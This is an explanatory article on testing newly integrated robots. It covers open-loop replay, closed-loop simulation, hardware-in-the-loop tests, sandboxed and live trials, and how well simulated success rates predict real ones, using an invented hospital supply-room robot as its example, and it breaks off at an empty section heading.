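# Testing a newly integrated robot in live trials: what simulation, closed-loop tests and sandboxes can and cannot show

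## The robot under test and the kinds of test

Engineers test a robot to find out, before people rely on it, whether it does its job and how it fails. They can read the robot's program, run it on recorded data, run it in a simulator, try the physical machine in a closed-off space, or try it at its real job under supervision. These methods differ greatly in cost and danger, and they support different conclusions. Many newer robots also run on a *policy*, the part of the software that turns observations such as camera images into actions. A policy is often a neural network that its makers trained on recordings of people steering the robot by remote control, and nobody can read such a network the way an engineer reads ordinary code.

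In an invented example, a hospital has just installed a wheeled robot with one arm in its supply room. A nurse enters a request on a screen, and the robot drives to the right shelf, takes down a box of gloves or a bag of saline, and puts it in a tote by the door. The vendor trained the policy in its own workshop, on a copy of the shelving. A separate *safety controller*, a much simpler program on its own computer, limits speed and force and stops the robot when a person comes too close, whatever the policy commands. The *integrated robot* consists of the wheels, arm, cameras, software, policy, safety controller, and the supply room, including its lighting and the people who walk in.

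### Why working parts fail together

A robot counts as newly integrated when engineers have put a new policy into an old body or moved a robot with a good record to a new site. Either change alone can make the robot fail at its tasks. In *Shadow*, Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) trained policies on one make of robot arm and ran them unchanged on other arms in simulation. Success rates were close to zero on all six tasks, including a simple stacking task that the original arm completed 97% of the time.

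The change of site can be much subtler. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a policy that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the lab, the team ran the policy again from the same starting arrangements of the shirt, and it failed all eight times. Four of those failures came on arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in all ten attempts, so bad luck is a poor explanation, though the team did not report what in the room had caused the failures.

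Systems engineers have long known that testing each part separately doesn't test the whole system. NASA's outline for a test plan starts with parts, then covers larger assemblies, the complete system, and finally the outside things the system connects with. *System Verification*, a page in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, defines verifying an assembled system as checking every interface and interaction between its elements. But a learned policy has many interfaces that nobody documented as requirements, such as the camera's position in the workshop, the height of the shelves and the brightness of the lamps, all of which shaped the training data.

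Suppose the installer's bracket holds the supply-room robot's camera 2 cm to the left of where it sat in the workshop. The camera passes its test because the picture is sharp. The policy passes its test on images from the workshop. The arm moves exactly as commanded. But every box now appears a little further to the right in the image, and the policy outputs the movement that was correct for such an image in the workshop. The fingers close on the edge of the box or miss it. The safety controller does nothing because speed and force stay within their limits.

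The evidence on how much a 2 cm camera shift matters is mixed. In *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that in simulation, shifts of up to 2 cm with up to 3° of rotation lowered the success rate from 84.5% to 82.0%, over 200 runs in each condition. Chance alone could produce that difference. In their trials on a physical arm, moving the camera about 7 cm, with a few degrees of rotation, lowered the success rate from 92.5% to 60%, even though the robot had a second camera on its wrist.

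Lepert and colleagues got a worse result on hardware. They added random errors to the camera's calibration, and with a typical error of 1 cm and 5° per run, success at putting a mug in a container dropped from 98% to 64%. At 2 cm and 10° it was 20%. With a wider, hexagonal object, success fell from 76% to 16% and then to 0%. Their method uses the calibration to mask the robot out of the picture, so it is probably more sensitive to these errors than most. The rotation may have done more harm than the shift, because at a distance of 60 cm, one degree of error displaces a point by about a centimetre. A 2 cm shift without rotation might have little effect on the hospital's robot, but only a test of the assembled machine can show whether that is so.

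Parking errors look like a bigger worry for a robot on wheels, such as the supply-room robot, which parks afresh for every request. When Li, Han and colleagues shifted the arm's base by 10 cm relative to the table, success fell to 40%, and to 30% when they shifted the camera too. The arm measures its hand position from its own base, so a target learned from one base position lands in the wrong place from another. In a task of putting toast in a toaster, the arm reached for the slot's old position in almost every trial with the base shifted. In *Mobi-π*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated from simulated runs that random parking errors with a spread of about 3 cm would halve a policy's success at turning a stove knob.

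### The tests, in order of closeness to use

*Code review* means examining the program without running the robot. People read it, tools scan it for known kinds of error, or someone proves mathematically that it has a certain property. Reviewers examine the real program but have to make assumptions about the robot's body and the room. Review takes engineers' time but no robot time. It can settle quite a lot about the safety controller, which is short and explicit, and much less about the policy. Well-formed output can also be useless. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that writes planning problems for robots. Its output was syntactically correct at least 99% of the time, yet in its hardest domain, before any robot had moved, only 58% of the problems led to a plan that an automatic checker accepted.

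An *open-loop test*, or replay, runs the software on recorded inputs, so its outputs do not affect the inputs that follow. The vendor could feed the policy images from old demonstrations and compare its commands with the human operator's at the same moments. This tests the policy on thousands of real images overnight without moving the robot, but it cannot show how small errors would build on one another once the robot moves.

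In a *closed-loop test*, the robot's actions change its next inputs. *Closed-loop simulation* does this without hardware. The policy commands a simulated arm, and the simulator works out how the box moves and what the camera would show next. Only the software is real; the simulator models everything else, including friction, light and the people in the room. Building a decent model of the supply room might take weeks. After that, each *rollout* (one run from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit) needs only computing time. Li, Luo and colleagues point out that if engineers fix every random element, a rerun reproduces the same rollout and adds no new sample. Even a varied set of rollouts can support only limited conclusions because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the same system behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. Simulation is still useful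 for screening out bad policies before physical trials. Lepert and colleagues never ran their unmodified policies on the physical arms, because the simulated results were so bad that they thought it unsafe for the hardware.

A *hardware-in-the-loop test* connects real components to a simulation of the rest of the robot and its surroundings. The hospital's vendor might take the robot's actual computers and safety controller, send them electrical signals that imitate the sensors, and feed their motor commands into a simulated arm in a simulated room. Because the timing and wiring are real, the test can catch a stop signal that arrives late. Engineers can also cut a sensor wire on purpose without a heavy arm swinging about. The test needs a special rig, and the simulation has to keep pace with the real components, so a ten-minute task takes ten minutes to test.

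A *sandboxed trial* uses the complete physical robot in a space arranged so that failures do little harm. For the supply-room robot, that could be a fenced area with a copy of the shelf, padded boxes and nobody inside. The body, the cameras and the physics are real, but the setting is made of props. Each rollout needs robot time, a person near the stop button, and someone to put the boxes back.

A *live trial* is a planned, supervised test of the physical robot doing its real task, in or close to its real setting. The robot fetches real supplies for actual requests while an observer follows it. Almost nothing is simulated, but the supervision can make the trial less realistic, since staff may behave more carefully with an engineer in the room. The trial takes staff time and puts stock and people at some risk.

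*Monitored use* is ordinary work with records, alarms and someone on call. Everything is real, so failures affect the hospital. This provides many requests to learn from, but nobody watches each one, so a wrong item may go unnoticed until a nurse opens the tote.

Later tests in this order rest on fewer assumptions, but engineers have less control over them. They can rerun a simulated failure exactly, but they cannot recreate the exact conditions in a supply room at 3 p.m. on a particular Tuesday.

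### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification* from *validation*, and any of the tests above can serve either purpose. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, meaning every sentence in the specification containing "shall". Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The handbook lists the same four methods for both: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration.

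The supply-room robot's specification might state that the arm shall move no faster than 25 cm per second when a person is within a metre, and that the robot shall deliver a box from a stocked shelf within two minutes. The robot could meet both requirements and still be useless if the specification assumes neat shelves but nurses in a hurry push boxes to the back, or if they leave a trolley where the robot parks. NASA acknowledges that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, and its main remedy is an early, realistic account of how people will operate the product. It also wants the expected users to carry out the validation wherever possible. In the hospital, those users are the nurses, and a demonstration by the vendor's engineers is a weak substitute for testing by them.

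NASA's handbook also separates validation, which covers expected conditions, from qualification testing, which covers the worst conditions the product must survive. A successful week of ordinary requests therefore doesn't show what the robot will do in a power cut. NASA also advises fully validating only the first of several units and giving later ones a simpler acceptance test. This is reasonable for identical products in similar surroundings, but it suits a learned policy badly because the policy's performance depends on the room. The shirt-folding policy, for example, failed after a lab was reorganised. A hospital that buys the vendor's tenth robot therefore needs to have it fully validated, as if it were the first.

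### What to ask of a test result

Readers of a trial report first need to know which system the testers actually ran. NASA wants a validation report to record the version and form of the product, the version of the expectations, the equipment with its calibration data, and any gap between expected and actual results. For learned policies, the report should also record the control rate and how much past observation the policy receives. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that changing either one alters the system under evaluation. Lepert and colleagues had policies that could run 10 to 20 times a second, but the gripper in one set-up and a cautious motion command in the other limited them to twice a second, so their hardware results apply to the slower rate.

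A simulator can change the system under test in ways that are easy to miss. LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, reports positions relative to the room, whereas a physical arm measures from its own base. Li, Han and colleagues moved the simulated base by up to 10 cm and turned it by up to 15°. One publicly available policy lost 10.5 percentage points with LIBERO's coordinates and 22 points with coordinates measured from the base, as on a physical robot. The smaller loss applies to a robot that always receives its true parking position, which the hospital's robot will not.

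An average success rate can hide how much a robot's performance depends on the conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies that succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from one of the others. A tester who happened to pick different arrangements for the two policies could have made either look far better. The hospital needs the result to come with its *operating conditions*: the stated range of places, objects, people, speeds and lighting for which someone proposes to approve the robot.

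The *judge* is whatever decides whether a rollout succeeded. It might be a person, a written rule, a sensor reading or a trained model. People disagree more than one would expect. Three researchers on that shirt-folding team once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup back on the table and knock it over. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Li, Luo and colleagues report that on one benchmark of robot failures, the best of thirteen detectors built on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

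The remaining question is which claim the result is supposed to support. There are four that people often run together.

One claim is that the robot can do the task. A single unassisted success is enough to show this if the judge scored it correctly, and a vendor's video may be good evidence.

To show that the robot is better than an alternative, such as last year's policy or a nurse walking to the supply room, testers have to compare the two under matched conditions. The comparison shows only which option is better, and both could be poor.

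To claim that the robot succeeds at a given rate, such as nine requests in ten, testers need many rollouts under conditions like those of actual use. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a figure of about 100 physical rollouts for a margin of error of plus or minus ten percentage points.

Success scores are a bad guide to whether the robot causes harm less often than a given rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions separately when they tested robots that flip and serve a pancake. One policy completed the task in 11 of 17 attempts and collided with something in two of them, while another completed only 4 of 23 and hit nothing. These are too few attempts to rank the two on safety, but they show that a higher success score doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. Serious harm is also rare, so a robot can easily get through a short trial without causing any. If the supply-room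 robot injured someone on average once in a thousand pickups, it would still complete a day of fifty pickups without injuring anyone about 95% of the time. A claim about the rate of harm therefore has to rest partly on other evidence, such as tests of whether the safety controller stops the arm.

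## Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A policy can match a human operator's recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail within seconds of taking control. Suppose the supply-room vendor replays a demonstration in which the arm reaches for a box of gloves. At one step, the policy's command is 2 mm to the left of the operator's. The engineers log a 2 mm error, and the replay moves on to the next recorded image, in which the arm is exactly where the operator put it.

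On the real robot, the arm moves 2 mm too far, and the next image shows it there. If the operator never strayed to that position, the training data contain no example of how to get back from it. The policy has only roughly similar training images to draw on, so its next error may be 4 mm. The following image resembles the recordings even less, and a few dozen steps later the fingers may be pushing against the shelf. Engineers call this *compounding error*. Replay hides it because each new recorded image shows the arm back on the operator's path.

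### How fast the errors can grow

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave its classic error bound, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024) restate in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* In this bound, T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's own path. Each step that goes wrong adds 1 to the run's total loss.

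Suppose a policy makes a wrong choice on an average of ε = 0.001 of its steps, and a run lasts T = 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten commands a second. The policy then makes εT = 0.1 wrong choices per run on average. If each wrong choice spoils only its own step, the expected number of bad steps per run is also 0.1. If the policy never recovers from a wrong choice, the worst case is that all the wrong choices fall on the first step. One run in ten then goes wrong immediately and all 100 of its steps are bad, which gives an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 bad steps per run, or εT². The same wrong choices spread evenly over the run would give about 5. Doubling the length of the run doubles the 0.1 to 0.2 but quadruples the worst case from 10 to 40.

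How close a robot comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. In 2011 Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the policy controls the robot, an expert labels the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the engineers retrain the policy on those labels. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little added error, the expected total error grows with T instead of T². For the supply-room robot, this would mean paying an operator to show the arm how to recover from its mistakes.

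Foster and colleagues showed that engineers can sometimes avoid the T² penalty without an expert to consult during training. Their result applies to training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. It assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, one network used at every step, and a network that can represent the expert exactly. Under those conditions, the upper bound on the error grows only in proportion to T, and if the total score for a run has a fixed maximum, the bound doesn't grow with T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

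A robot arm's commands are continuous numbers, so a policy will almost never match the operator's exactly, and a theory that counts exact matches does not apply. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured errors by their size. They proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody interferes. Their proof uses two machines whose demonstrations are too alike to tell apart. The expert's way of steadying one machine destabilises the other, so a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well must go wrong on one of them.

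Some common techniques help limit the growth of errors. A policy can output several actions at once and execute them as a block, or draw its actions from a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct ways of doing the task. In a simulated example from Simchowitz and colleagues, plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and blocks of four or eight actions improved it further. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations also help. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

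These results cover worst cases and idealised networks, and nobody can check most of their assumptions in a supply room. But they show that a replay error can't be converted into a failure rate. In the example above, the same ε of 0.001 is compatible with an expected cost of 0.1 or 10.

### Replay scores against driving scores

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's intended path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds. It gets points for progress and comfort, and loses most or all of them if it causes a collision or leaves the road. The other cars either react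 to the simulated car or follow their recorded paths.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, other cars react | Closed-loop, other cars follow the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small learned network) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed (rules plus short simulations) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

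PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though it receives no information about other vehicles, only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. In one scenario that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, its errors built up until the car left the road. The rule-based IDM stayed on the road there, but got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver. Replay can therefore also penalise good behaviour, such as a robot arm reaching around the left of a box when the operator went around the right.

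Even the human's own path drops to 80 when the other cars react, presumably because those cars no longer do what the human was responding to.

The comparison does favour PDM-Closed somewhat. The planner chooses between possible paths with a scoring rule that closely resembles the benchmark's closed-loop score, and the reacting cars follow the same IDM rules that it uses. The shared IDM rules can't explain much of its advantage, since it did just as well when the other cars followed their recordings. The similar scoring rule may explain more, but it doesn't explain why the learned planners did worse in closed loop than plain IDM.

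A better replay score can predict closed-loop driving more accurately. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners that had both replay and closed-loop scores. Among seven of them, distance from the human's path was a poor predictor of driving score in the CARLA simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction, and chance could easily produce that. The planner with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. A newer replay score, which checks the planned path for collisions, departures from the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score among eight planners, where 1 would be perfect.

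The comparison covered only eight planners, and the driving was also simulated. Replay and driving still ranked some planners in a different order. SafeDrive came third on the newer replay score but fifth on driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for going too slowly. Replay is poor at detecting that kind of caution because the recording fixes how far the car gets. A combined closed-loop score can also hide differences in how planners drive. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners scored within 0.02 of each other, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions.

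A vendor who has to rely on replay should therefore probably check whether each command would have hit the shelf, as well as how much it differed from the operator's. Replay is also more reliable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which replay error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of networks, but the relationship did not hold between families. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one score from real recordings and one from a reactive closed loop, because the closed-loop score depends partly on the quirks of its simulator.

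### The endoscope that lunged

*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example on real hardware. The researchers wanted a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip, to line up with an opening and advance through it. They had no recordings of this task, but they had 100 of an endoscope steering towards a target in a pig's stomach and 100 of another endoscope moving through a model colon. A coding agent combined the two. A policy trained on the first set steered the endoscope, and a rule commanded it forward after four consecutive predictions that little bending was needed.

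Offline replay seemed to support the idea, since the rule called for forward motion more often in images where the tip was well aligned than in images where it was not. But on the physical robot, the controller completed none of 16 insertions, and the supervisor had to press the emergency stop every time. The forward command jumped in every attempt, typically after 0.15 seconds, and nothing in the controller made it stop on contact. The team then ended the test for safety.

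The lunge came too soon to be explained by a slow build-up of small errors. An engineer who looked closely at the replayed commands might have spotted the jump. But none of the recordings included an endoscope that had just lunged, so replay could not show what happened next. The replay test was also weak because the recordings came from two other tasks. Replaying real insertions might have given more warning.

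A second result in the study shows that replay can mislead even when the recordings match the task. The team tested a dummy controller that ignored the camera and repeated the operator's previous action, which the replay supplied at every step. Its error was lower than that of the trained policies because operators change their commands gradually, so the last command predicts the next one very well. The dummy is useless without an operator to copy. Any vendor who quotes a low replay error should also report this dummy's error for comparison.

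Replay was of some use to Ng and colleagues, leading the agent to discard an early version of its steering and navigation policies whose errors were slightly higher than those of a simpler network. The remaining progress came from physical trials. The team switched to a single learned policy with a limit on how quickly the forward command could rise, and over four generations successful insertions rose from 2 in 21 attempts to 17 in 21. From the third generation onwards, the training data included the robot's own failures, relabelled so that the right action just before a failure was to stop advancing, an approach similar to DAgger. A parallel line of policies that learned only from its own successes never exceeded 3 in 21. The two lines also differed in their instructions and execution settings, so the failure data may not explain the whole difference.

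### What closes the loop

A closed-loop test avoids replay's main weakness, but something has to turn the robot's actions into its next inputs. If a model does this, the test can reveal only the faults that the model allows for. The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the ignition sequence started. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the rocket's inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement.

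The rocket carried two identical units, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine helped align the unit before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large, and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

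The engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, with much of the real equipment connected. But they had replaced both inertial units with software that imitated their output. This software supplied plausible measurements for every trajectory but did not contain the faulty conversion, so no number of simulated flights could have triggered the fault.

The project originally planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but dropped the plan in 1992 for three reasons. The units had already passed their own tests, the test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software, and a broken unit is easier to simulate with a model than with a working unit. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It thought the project should have accepted less precise signals to test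 the whole system, and concluded that the tests could have detected the failure if they had included the units.

Testing one unit alone would have revealed the fault if someone had fed it signals matching Ariane 5's trajectory. Nobody did, because the unit's specification did not include that trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure. Simulation could therefore find the fault once it included the real software and the right trajectory. The Board recommended closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

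The supply-room vendor faces the same choice with the safety controller. It's convenient to replace the controller in simulation with a few lines of code that stop the arm when a person comes within a metre. That code will work every time, even if the real controller has a fault in its wiring, start-up sequence or arithmetic. A test report should therefore list which components were real and which were simulated.

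### The paused clock

Many simulators also misrepresent time. A simulator advances in small steps and can wait for the policy's command before taking the next one. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, the simulation pauses while the model computes and task deadlines count only simulated time, so a model that takes ten seconds to respond loses none of its allotted time. *OpenRUA* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a coding agent that controls a robot, and allows the agent up to 240 minutes per episode.

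*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) shows how much time a test can leave uncounted when the robot pauses. It tested five systems in simulation and on a cheap physical arm. One was a language-model agent that writes control programs and leaves the grasping to a learned policy. The physical arm held still while the model computed, and the time limit, 30 seconds for most tasks, counted only control steps. The agent took a median of 197 seconds of real time per attempt, compared with 38 seconds for the two fastest learned policies. In one successful attempt, the agent placed a pair of tongs between two objects within the 30-second limit, but the attempt lasted 9.2 minutes in real time.

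These timings include failures, so a policy that fails early can look fast. The agent also succeeded more often than any learned policy. For objects on a table, a wait of a few minutes is only a nuisance. Hickok lists the hidden time among the benchmark's limitations.

A ten-second pause could be dangerous in the supply room, because a nurse walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time. In a simulator that pauses while the policy computes, the nurse stays where she is. Short delays matter too. If the arm moves at 25 cm per second and the policy takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, the arm travels 5 cm before a command based on that image arrives. In the paused simulator, the arm doesn't move during processing, so the policy always acts on a current image.

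Pausing the simulated clock while the policy computes is defensible when testing whether an agent can work out a task at all, because the result doesn't depend on the speed of the testers' computers. For a robot that will work near people, engineers should let the clock run while the policy computes, preferably on the robot's own computer, or delay each command by the computing time they have measured on the real machine.

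### What a closed-loop pass establishes

Suppose the supply-room software completes 480 of 500 simulated fetches in real time, with the real safety controller connected. The vendor then knows that the connected parts exchange messages quickly enough and in the right format and units. The vendor also knows that the control loop is stable, at least for the weights, friction and delays in the simulator, so the arm settles on the box instead of swinging back and forth.

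When the vendor updates the policy, engineers can rerun the 500 fetches with the same starting positions and simulated people, and look for fetches that used to succeed and now fail. If the new version completes all 480 that succeeded before, the update has broken nothing that those tests cover. The 20 failures also need checking, because the judge may be wrong. Li and colleagues report that in an analysis of OpenRUA's failed episodes, about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the robot's instructions or contradicted them.

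None of this covers a fault in a part that a model replaced, or a situation that nobody thought to simulate, such as a torn box or a bag of saline that sags over the shelf's edge. A result of 480 out of 500 also doesn't mean that the robot will complete 96% of its fetches in the hospital. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the physical robot.

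## How well simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers test how well simulated scores predict real ones by running the same policies in a simulator and on a physical robot and comparing the results. The scores are usually correlated, sometimes closely. But a simulated success rate can be 30 percentage points too high or 70 too low, and a simulator that ranks one group of policies correctly may rank another group badly.

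### What simulators get wrong

A simulator computes motion from the forces on each object. It can do this well for an arm moving through empty air, but contact is much harder to simulate. When the simulated supply-room robot closes its fingers on a cardboard box, a small error in the friction, the stiffness of the cardboard or the spot where each finger touches can decide whether the box stays in the grip or slips out.

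Engineers rarely measure the friction and mass of every object. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from a single video and uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that used typical densities from GPT-4 or a web search. When the researchers varied the mass of a drinks can, the friction of the gripper and the friction in a cabinet's joints over plausible ranges, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

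Both SIMPLER and SO-101 Bench, a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, are largely or wholly limited to rigid objects. A simulator with that limit would treat a bag of saline as a solid that can't change shape. Soft objects can be simulated, but someone has to build a model of the specific objects involved. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates in its larger runs.

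The simulated arm can also respond differently from the real one. When Li, Hsu and colleagues gave the simulated arm the real controller's stiffness and damping settings and replayed a recorded grasp, the gripper missed the can. They had to adjust the settings until the simulated arm followed the recorded path.

The simulated arm's appearance can strongly affect a policy's score. A policy called Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its standard colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after the team repainted it to match the real one. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. When the team later wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. In this case, the simulation had correctly exposed a weakness that nobody had yet tested for on the real robot.

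Simulations can easily leave out sensor noise and wear entirely. A simulated gripper does not degrade over ten thousand grasps unless someone models the wear. Hickok cites a test site with many low-cost arms where a camera became misaligned and objects wore down during the evaluation.

Rodney Brooks warned in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992) that programs that work well on simulated robots were very likely to fail on real ones, because real sensing and movement are so hard to simulate. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with different amounts of random noise. The controllers transferred best when the noise roughly matched that of the real robot. With too little noise, evolution could settle on behaviour that depended on the simulator's unrealistic precision, and with too much, it could find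 behaviour that depended on the noise.

If a vendor spends months improving a policy against one simulated supply room, the score may rise because the policy has adapted to that simulator's errors. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) similarly argues that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn gains in simulation into gains on a robot. Its remedy is to test on many automatically generated scenes instead of one careful copy of a real room, so that a policy has less chance to adapt to any one of them.

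### Three measures of agreement

Suppose researchers test N policies. Let Sᵢ and Rᵢ be policy i's success rates in simulation and on the real robot, and let S̄ and R̄ be the averages of these rates over all N policies.

*Pearson's r* measures how close the points come to a straight line when someone plots real scores against simulated ones:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

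A correlation (r) of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. r doesn't depend on the line's position, so adding 30 points to every simulated score leaves it unchanged. Li, Hsu and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. A simulator can rank every policy correctly and still have an r below 1 if the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved. If the policies have similar real success rates, small random differences can change r drastically.

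*Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a policy's rank in simulation and its rank on the robot, and no two policies tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

The rank correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. But swapping two policies that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they perform almost equally well or very differently.

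Li, Hsu and colleagues proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, to deal with this. For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. For pairs in the right order, it is zero. The MMRV takes each policy's worst violation and averages these over all the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ, where Vᵢⱼ = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses policies i and j, and 0 otherwise

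Zero is the best score. Like ρ, it ignores the level.

### Five policies on the same 45 layouts

Hickok's comparison on SO-101 Bench is a good test case for the three measures because its design is simple and its counts are public. Five policies ran with the same weights in the simulator and on the physical arm. None was trained on real recordings from that set-up. One was the program-writing agent, which uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping. The other four were learned policies, including Galaxea 0.5 on its own.

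The comparison used 45 object layouts, three for each combination of five task types and three levels of object unfamiliarity. To match the real objects' positions to the simulated ones, Hickok projected the simulated objects' outlines onto the overhead camera's view of the real table. An operator scored the real attempts by the simulator's rules. The training data did not include the real room.

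| Policy | Simulated successes | Real successes | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) | 9 points |

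Pearson's r is the same whether it is calculated from counts or percentages. The five policies averaged 25.2 successes in simulation and 15.8 on the robot. The agent was 12.8 above the simulation average and 13.2 above the robot average, so it adds 12.8 × 13.2 = 169 to the numerator of r. The products for all five policies add up to 359.2. The sums of squared deviations are 398.8 for simulation and 402.8 for the robot, so r = 359.2 / √(398.8 × 402.8) = 0.90.

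The ranking is the same in both columns, so every dᵢ is zero, ρ is 1 and the MMRV is 0. If the simulator had swapped GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, ρ would have been 0.90. Swapping Galaxea 0.5 and GR00T N1.7 would have given the same ρ, although that mistake could lead a buyer to choose a policy that succeeds less than half as often. The MMRV would differ, at 0.03 for the first swap and 0.12 for the second.

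Five policies in random order would match the real ranking once in 120 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the agreement. But the real ranking is uncertain, since a single success separates π0.5 from MolmoAct2. Hickok's 95% intervals run from 0.66 to 0.97 for r and from 0 to 0.169 for the MMRV. They account for random variation between episodes but not for the choice of policies, so five other policies might have given different results. Giving partial credit on the four-object task was enough to lower ρ to 0.90.

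The simulator predicted the success rates themselves much less accurately, overestimating all five by 9 to 31 points. This was partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and therefore easier to knock out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Knocking the bin also caused five of the agent's 16 real failures.

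The bin can explain at most part of the gap. On the tasks that use it, the five policies together succeeded in 67% of simulated attempts and 40% of real ones. On the other tasks the figures were 49% and 32%, still a gap of 17 points. Hickok also shrank many of the larger objects in the simulator to 70–90% of their real size, which may have made them easier to handle.

Matched layouts also allow a comparison of individual attempts. Of the 126 attempts that succeeded in simulation, only 69 also succeeded on the physical robot, while 89 of the 99 that failed in simulation also failed on the robot. On this benchmark, a simulated failure predicted the real outcome much better than a simulated success did. Some of the mismatch would remain even with a perfect simulator, because policies with random elements can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same start.

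### When the simulated score is too low

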